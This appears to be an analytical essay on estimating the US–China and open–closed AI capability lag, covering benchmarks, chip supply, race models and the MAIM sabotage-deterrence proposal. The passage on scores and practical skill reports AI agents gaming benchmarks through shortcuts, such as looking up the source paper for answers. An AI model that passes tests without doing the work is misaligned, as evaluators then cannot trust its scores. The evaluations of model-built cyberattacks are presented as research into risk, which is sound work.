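| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the first two benchmarks but scored 14 to 17 points lower on the other three, which DeepSeek's report left out. One possible reason is that developers train their models to do well on popular public tests. That could explain the lower scores on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are not public. But the hacking challenges are public, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on them too, so it was probably also weaker at some kinds of work.

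### From many scores to one number

To compare models that are good at different things, CAISI puts them on one scale with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the method estimates difficulty as well as capability, it can compare models that attempted different tasks. A model that solves half of a hard set ranks above one that solves half of an easy set.

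On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should have succeeded about 93 per cent of the time.

A single number for the gap depends on which skills it counts and how much weight each gets. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gives 58 per cent of the weight in its Intelligence Index to short coding problems and tasks in which a model works as an agent, according to scaling01. A developer whose models are strong at those tasks but weak at abstract puzzles will look closer to the leaders on that index than on CAISI's scale.

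### A lag worked from dates and scores

The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks in a similar way into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Three entries in the index are enough to calculate a lag.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, closed) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

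Kimi K2.6 had overtaken GPT-5 but had not reached Gemini 3 Pro. Its lag is 256 days if we count from GPT-5 and 153 days if we count from Gemini 3 Pro. We can also draw a straight line between the two American scores and find when it crossed 151.60:

(151.60 − 150.00) ÷ (153.45 − 150.00) = 0.46

0.46 × 103 days = 48 days after 7 August, or 24 September 2025

That date is 208 days before 20 April. The same three scores therefore give a lag of 5.0, 6.8 or 8.4 months, depending only on how an analyst fills the gap between two releases.

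Epoch AI uses another rule, which accounts for uncertainty in the scores. It recalculates the index many times from random redraws of the benchmark results, and says that an open model may have caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Epoch used this lenient rule to compare the best open model with the earlier leaders for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and found an average lag of four months. The average would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score.

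An average over days also depends on when models are released, because a lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind when it came out and 191 days behind on 28 May, counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, although neither model had changed.

Epoch also measured the gap in points and found that open models trailed by an average of eight, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. Converting the eight points into time at OpenAI's pace would therefore give a lag about twice as long as Epoch's four months, from the same data.

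All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A government that wants to know how long its advantage will last needs to forecast how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which can be much longer. The blogger Scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, but projected that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026. Both calculations use provisional scores that he worked out himself.

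### The estimates of 2026

The published estimates compare different groups of models on different skills.

| Source, 2026 | Compared | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open with best closed models | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with American models | General scale | About 6 months |
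| AISI, July | Open with closed models | Cyberattacks only | 4–7 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 with American models | General index | 4.4–5.3 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists two later findings. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. In October, Epoch put the lag in cyberattacks at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. That is longer than most of AISI's range, but Epoch used different tests and a newer model, so the two figures do not show that the gap had grown. AISI's series is a better guide to the trend up to July, and it shows the cyber gap narrowing from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

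Comparing open models with closed ones is different from comparing Chinese models with American ones. Meta, an American company, has published open-weight models, and the Chinese company Alibaba has kept some of its models closed. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones, with a range of four to 14 months. It put the gap between open and closed models at three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The two comparisons have since come to overlap more, because the leading open-weight models of 2026 in these tests were Chinese.

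Several tests of one model show how much the definitions matter. GLM-5.2 had one release date and one set of parameters, yet testers matched it with four different American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page, used the Artificial Analysis index for one of these matches.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
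| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| All fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| Attack on a simulated company network (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

(The last four lags are calculated from release dates.) This one model's lags span 3.3 months, and the headline estimates in the earlier table range from four to eight months, so most of the apparent disagreement between the evaluators could come from what each chose to measure. CAISI and AISI chose the same American model where they measured nearly the same skill.

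AISI treats its result from the simulated network as weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

The gap looks different again when measured as a percentage. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst reported in October that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3 per cent, from 15 per cent earlier in the year. He was comparing scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a test with a maximum of 100. As both countries' models approach that maximum, the percentage gap has to shrink, even if the trailing country is still as many months behind.

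Some weeks later, Tom's Hardware warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months, partly because Chinese firms were finding it harder to get chips. It quoted scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 28 per cent. New American models had come out in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method. The article also described Epoch's six to seven months as a gap "in intelligence", although Epoch's finding was about cyberattacks. Writers who quoted German air strength in 1939 without saying whether the figure included transports made the same kind of mistake.

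### Do developers overstate their scores?

In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) found 194 cases, on 15 benchmarks, in which both the developer and an independent tester had published a score for the same model. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers (*p* = 0.29).

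The study found no significant difference between the two countries' developers. This is good evidence against the idea that only Chinese firms inflate their scores, but the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The width of the confidence interval implies that the gap between the two scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points across cases. If half the cases came from each country, one country's developers would have had to exaggerate by about three points more than the other's for the difference to be significant.

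The five-point gap could arise without exaggeration, because a developer knows which prompts and settings suit its model and an outsider may get less out of it. CAISI notes that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of such differences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that developers often use non-standard prompts and that outside tests often give substantially lower scores. It also describes how Meta entered a public leaderboard with a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the model it released.

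Inflating a success rate by five percentage points would change the estimated lag by slightly less than a month. By CAISI's figures, the American frontier gained about 460 points, or about 54 a month, in the eight and a half months between GPT-5, which CAISI found similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5. Raising a success rate from 74 to 79 per cent is worth about 48 points on the same scale. If developers in both countries inflate their scores equally, much of that effect cancels out. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks mattered far more, accounting for most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates. Donahue's method can't detect this kind of bias, since it compares scores on benchmarks that the developer chose to report.

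Few scores can be checked in this way. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of them. A developer and an outsider had both reported a result for just 180. For those 180, the developers had published none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders had published about 17 per cent of them. Outside checks were rarest for general benchmarks and for those that test models as agents, and much of the argument about national leads depends on these two kinds.

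### Scores and practical skill

Even an honest score can be too high or too low as a measure of what a model can do in practice.

A score is too high when the model finds a way to pass the test without doing the work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) measured the size of this error by subtracting the score a model earned without a shortcut from the score it earned with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In five cases with suitable data, shortcuts raised the score by between 0.447 and 1.00. In the worst case, a scoring fault gave full marks to an empty submission. In another, models searched for the scientific paper that contained the answer. Investigators had already found a flaw in each of these cases, so the results show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

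Public benchmarks may also overstate some developers' abilities more than others'. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private ones. Epoch also thinks its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason. But the post also warns that private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because testers often rent Chinese models from third-party hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly will make it look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 itself.

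Testers can also underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to get its best performance. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to tune its tools for them. Scores also go out of date. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines academic papers that report results from old models, such as GPT-3.5, and asks whether readers can learn anything from them about what AI can currently do.

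A model's average result can understate what it can achieve over repeated attempts. In the 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. However, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If attempts are independent and the true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for that rate. The simulation also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network with both would be harder to attack.

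The price of a run affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run of the same simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would be useful only if the model sometimes succeeded, and it did worse on this simulation than an American model seven months older.

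A model can also be months behind and still do serious damage. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. A lag in months measures how long ago the leader could do something similar, so it can't be used to tell whether the follower is skilled enough for a particular task.

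### What running the rival's model changes

CAISI, AISI and Epoch do not compare their work with interwar air intelligence, so the parallels here come from comparing their methods with the historical record. The closest parallel is the captured Zero, which Americans repaired and flew, settling most of their argument about its weight and speed. When a developer releases a model's weights, rivals can get an intact copy the same day, and every copy is identical, whereas a captured fighter might be damaged or badly maintained.

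Such testing removes much of the uncertainty about equipment performance. American officers could hardly have gone on believing that Japan could build only copies if they had flown each new Japanese aircraft in the month it entered service. Testing also leaves less room for mirror-imaging. The Bureau of Ordnance dismissed intelligence about Japan's oxygen torpedo partly because its own engineers had failed to make one, but an evaluator who doubts that a Chinese laboratory can match an American result can run the model to check.

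Some mirror-imaging can remain in the way the test is run. For tasks that need several steps, CAISI ran every model in the same software framework so that the results would be comparable. A model trained to work with different tools might do better in its developer's own setup, just as a captured fighter may do better with pilots who have learned its proper tactics. Nobody has shown that using a shared framework explains much of the Chinese lag.

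Scores that a developer publishes about itself are more like the guided tours of German aircraft factories. General Vuillemin's hosts misled him by showing him a real aircraft and carefully choosing what he saw. DeepSeek's published science score was also accurate, but the benchmarks it selected made its model look better than CAISI's selection did. The parallel is partial, because publishing one's best results is ordinary commercial practice and need not be meant to deceive. CAISI could also run the tests that DeepSeek had left out, whereas Vuillemin could not inspect the factories he had not seen.

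A rival's published parameters are a poor guide to other parts of its capability, such as how many copies it can run at once, how fast its next model will improve, and what it has not released. Those questions are closer to the ones Germany got wrong about the Soviet Union, where counting the formations near the frontier was much easier than judging what lay behind them.

Good test results may also fail to change minds. American officers had good data on Japan's B5N and still did not conclude that Japan could design its own aircraft. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes something like the opposite error in Washington, where many people talk as though China were winning even though evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind. She thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources, such as electricity, for usable capability.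 Her argument is strong against the claim that China is ahead but weaker against the claim that it is catching up, because a country can be months behind and still be closing the gap, as AISI found for cyberattacks between 2025 and July 2026.

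## Hidden AI capability and the cost of misjudging it

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners only, so most outsiders could not test it even by paying for access. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Chinese laboratories also seem to be starting to keep their best models private. To judge a rival's full capability, outsiders therefore need evidence about its unreleased models, computing power and researchers, and about how quickly it could expand.

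### What outsiders can see

Outsiders learn about unreleased models from announcements, leaks and spying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that an unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. If so, governments with skilled hackers may know much more than the public does. But senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them in January 2025. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) cites their surprise as a possible failure of American intelligence. It may have been one, though officials can also be surprised when a warning never reaches them or they don't believe it.

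Computing power is easier to observe, because AI chips use electricity and give off heat. NVIDIA's widely used H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their power lines, and detect their heat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that inspectors could easily find undeclared data centres from satellite images.

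That is probably true of the largest sites. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 7,700 H100s, and thirteen such sites could hold 100,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. They give only a 70 per cent probability that the true number falls in that range, and they think they probably missed facilities in China. Hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw power continuously, so electricity use alone cannot identify a data centre below 10 megawatts. Splitting a training run between many small sites would presumably slow it down, but a developer could still use the sites for other work.

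To estimate a site's computing capacity from its power supply, an analyst must also know which chips the site holds. Performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so chips two years newer do about 2.6 times as much work on the same electricity.

Evidence about researchers includes their publications, where they work and what former employees say. Anthropic and its critics agree that China has excellent AI researchers, but knowing who they are does not reveal what they are about to discover. DeepSeek's developers attributed R1's low cost partly to better algorithms, which satellite images cannot show. Publications may also stop when they matter most, as American papers on nuclear fission did around 1940.

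How fast a rival could expand depends partly on construction, which gives some warning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. But a company that already had enough chips could expand its research without new construction, by running more copies of an AI system that does research. The three authors consider a case in which 10,000 copies working at 100 times human speed make overall progress only ten times faster.

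### How far behind China is in chips

Published estimates of China's supply of AI chips differ widely, partly because they count different things. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps projecting that China's Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also cites a study of the computing power available to each country's AI sector.

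| What the estimate compares | American advantage |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's output with Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 |
| NVIDIA's output with Huawei's, 2027 | 50 to 1 |
| Computing power available in each country, if the US tightens its controls | about 11 to 1 |

If the study behind the last row is right, anyone who reads the 50 to 1 ratio as a comparison of the two countries would underestimate China's computing power by a factor of more than four. The first two rows leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The roadmaps describe plans, as the Rhineland programme did for the Luftwaffe, and either company could miss or exceed them.

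Huawei could still make as much as before, or more, despite the fall from 4 to 2 per cent. Its output would be unchanged if NVIDIA's doubled, and would grow by half if NVIDIA's tripled.

Chinese developers also use American chips. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. American law controls the sale of these chips but not remote access to them.

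Smuggling or renting a small share of NVIDIA's chips could change the ratio considerably. Suppose NVIDIA makes 100 units of computing power and Huawei makes 4. If Chinese developers smuggle or rent 5 of NVIDIA's units, they have 9 and everyone else has 95, so the advantage falls from 25:1 to less than 11:1. The smuggled and rented chips would then provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output, and outsiders find them the hardest to count.

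Even with an exact count of chips, rivals could misjudge each other's AI capability. Companies use chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and outsiders rarely know the split. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its benchmark scores. But a correlation can be high because the models range from tiny to enormous. If the models behind a 95 per cent correlation were spread evenly over a hundred-thousandfold range of computing power, a typical model's score would still differ from the trend by as much as a threefold change in computing power would shift it. So if one rival used three times as much computing power as another to train its model, either model could easily score higher.

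### Anthropic and its critic

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories. In its paper, it asks the American government to tighten chip controls, discourage distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model) and promote exports of American AI, all of which would probably help it commercially. It argues that these policies could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that without them China might draw nearly level. It puts the current lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. The 12 to 24 months is a forecast that depends on policy, so nobody can check it against today's models.

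Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He questioned seven assumptions that Anthropic used to argue from the chip figures that action was urgent, but he did not dispute the figures.

One of Ding's objections concerns timing. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, while the new paper gives 2028. The change may be smaller than Ding suggests, because its forecast is for such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, and arrival in 2027 would fit that too.

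Ding's objection about the spread of AI is stronger. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces. He adds that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. However, he gives little weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which would make the earlier technologies a poorer guide. Hacking may also be an exception, because attackers can use new software without building factories or retraining an army.

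Ding partly accepts Anthropic's claim that the Chinese government would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. China's rules on reporting software flaws might require this, but he cites a study that found them ambiguous. He also rejects the choice between American leadership and worldwide authoritarian AI, noting that the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

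An estimator's claim is weaker evidence if his interests would lead him to make it even if it were false. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a laboratory would say chip controls work if they do, and a 60 per cent chance that it would say so if they don't. A reader who began at 50 per cent confidence that the controls work should move to 60 per cent after hearing the laboratory say so. If the chances for an independent analyst were 80 and 20 per cent, hearing the claim from the analyst instead should move the reader to 80 per cent. If the laboratory would make the claim regardless, the reader should stay at 50 per cent and not go lower, because a motive to make a claim is not evidence that it is false.

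Anthropic's interest in the result is therefore a weak reason to reject the Huawei calculation, since other analysts can repeat it from the same roadmaps. It is a better reason to ask whether Anthropic passed over analyses that found a smaller gap. Its interest matters most for the estimate of 12 to 24 months, which depends on its own judgement. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, as when the Air Staff told the Cabinet in 1935 that it was overrating the Luftwaffe.

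Anthropic judges its sources by different standards. It treats Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages as confirmation that the controls work, but suggests that Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile to influence American policy. The executives also have an interest, because they want American chips. Their complaints still carry some weight, because a company that admits to a shortage may worry its investors. Ding has a stake in the argument too, since several of his objections rest on his own book. Readers can check his figures on cloud computing, just as they can check Anthropic's figures on chips.

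### How information affects a race

Several theorists have modelled whether developers take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability *x*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ with equal probability.
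2. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

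Each team then makes the best choice it can, given what the others choose. The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams.

| What the teams know | Risk when *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Risk when *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

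In this model, ignorance of capability is never more dangerous than knowledge of it, but it does not always eliminate the risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low. Such a team will probably lose to a better one, so a disaster usually requires both teams to be weak. When everyone's capability is public, a disaster is likely whenever the top two teams are close, even if both are strong. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge in the first column, but lower enmity makes it safer in the second.

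With public knowledge, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.5, and one with a lead of 1 chooses complete safety. This supports Anthropic's claim that a close race discourages precautions. Ding doubts that claim and quotes Armstrong and colleagues against it, but the passage he quotes concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. His warning that chip controls could damage cooperation is a better argument. If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety. If a policy raised the lead to 0.75 but also doubled *e* to 1, safety would fall to 0.75 and the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 25 per cent.

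Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model for two states. The better-placed state no longer always wins. If *k* is capability minus safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

e^(*mk*ᵢ) ÷ (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

(In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) A small advantage is more decisive when *m* is larger. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20.

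They found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is high. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public knowledge becomes riskier once *m* passes about 6. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting safety, so even close rivals take precautions, and a state that sees it is far behind may stop competing. When *m* is very high, a slight cut in safety can decide the race. But the difference is not always large. If luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent in both cases at these settings.

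Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness (*m*) is low early in research, when nobody knows what will work, and rises as the final steps become clear. If so, governments should share information about capabilities early and be more careful with it near the end. But governments may disagree about which stage they have reached, and the model assumes that both sides know *m*.

The balance also changes if the loser can cause a disaster while testing its own system, which seems realistic for AI because a laboratory does not have to be ahead to run a dangerous system. Each side then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. A large lead may not be safe either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others, which found that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A later version of that work, *Safety Not Guaranteed*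 (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), finds that a moderately hostile or weak laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The overestimate probably encouraged the American programme, but the United States built nearly all of its missiles after learning the truth, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. South Africa avoided a race by keeping its nuclear weapons secret. It assembled its first in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own.

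### Deterrence that depends on detection

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states use their knowledge of each other's projects to prevent a race. They think any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. The threatened state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. If every government expected this, none would try for a monopoly. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

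A state can deter only what it can detect. Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that it could detect enough:

- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress that comes from new algorithms.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it.
- Many laboratories, some working at several sites, would be hard to watch at once.
- Spying could itself raise tension, particularly since spies could use what they found to speed up their own country's work.

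Other critics raise related doubts. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that Washington could detect a secret Soviet nuclear test much more easily than it could judge how close a rival is to superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of three RAND critics finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI progress being reliable enough to justify starting a war.

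Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without their proposal. They suggest setting a red line at AI that does AI research without human involvement. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections.

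They are right that MAIM does not cause the uncertainty, but it makes a mistake more dangerous, because a government that misreads a rival's data centre might attack it. The red line they suggest is also hard to see from outside, since a data centre may look much the same in satellite images whether its chips are doing research or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise this problem and propose that AI systems inspect data centres without revealing secrets, but they call the idea "speculative".

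Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose 10 out of 200 suspicious projects are dangerous, and analysts identify 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. They will raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Better security could also make the proposal more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a state could threaten them only with missiles.

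### Which error costs more

Neither race model includes a developer that is confident but wrong about its rival, which was the usual problem in the 1930s. The public version of Armstrong and colleagues' model is easy to extend to this case. Suppose that *e* is 1, that the leader chooses its safety level based on the lead it believes it has, and that the rival knows the truth and responds as well as it can.

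| True lead | Believed lead | Winner | Risk of disaster | Risk if the leader knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Rival | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Rival | 80% | 40% |

In the first two rows, the leader overestimates the rival and gives up safety it could have kept. In the last two, it underestimates the rival, moves too slowly and loses. If the underestimate is large, the rival can win while still taking some precautions, so the risk of disaster falls. If it is small, the rival has to cut its own safety severely to overtake the leader, and the risk doubles. These results assume that losing is as bad as a disaster and that the rival is better informed than the leader.

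The best argument that overestimating a rival is worse than underestimating it is that an overestimate can bring about the danger that was feared. A government that thinks its rival is about to win may shorten its safety tests. The rival sees the rush and does the same, and each then has evidence that the other is racing. The American atomic bomb project began partly from fear of a German one, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind, and a developer that wrongly believes it is behind would presumably feel the same pressure. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when firms cannot observe each other well, those that would stop if their rivals did may each wait for the other to stop first. Under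 MAIM, an overestimate could also lead to an attack on a harmless project.

The best argument on the other side is that a government may not get a second chance after underestimating a rival. If AI research became ten times faster, a rival that reached that point six months earlier would make five years of ordinary progress in those six months. It might use its lead to disable other countries' weapons or sabotage their AI projects, and those countries could not recover by working harder afterwards. A government that has overestimated a rival can discover the mistake and change course, unless the mistake has already caused a disaster or a war.

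This disagreement depends largely on how much the winner would gain and how long the advantage would last. If Ding is right that AI will take a decade or more to change national power, a government that underestimates its rival has time to catch up, so risking a disaster to stay ahead makes little sense. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about automated research, that government might have only months to catch up. Historical evidence can't settle this, because no earlier technology improved itself.

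A government can prepare for surprise without racing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making a country's AI industry more resilient, so that a rival's lead would do less damage and there would be less reason to rush. Repairing software before an attacker gets a better model is a similar precaution. It is useful even if the attacker turns out to be weaker than expected, and it gives a rival little reason to feel threatened, so officials can sensibly base it on a high estimate of the attacker's capability. As with the estimates of German bombing, the same estimate would be a poor basis for other decisions, such as shortening safety tests or attacking a data centre.
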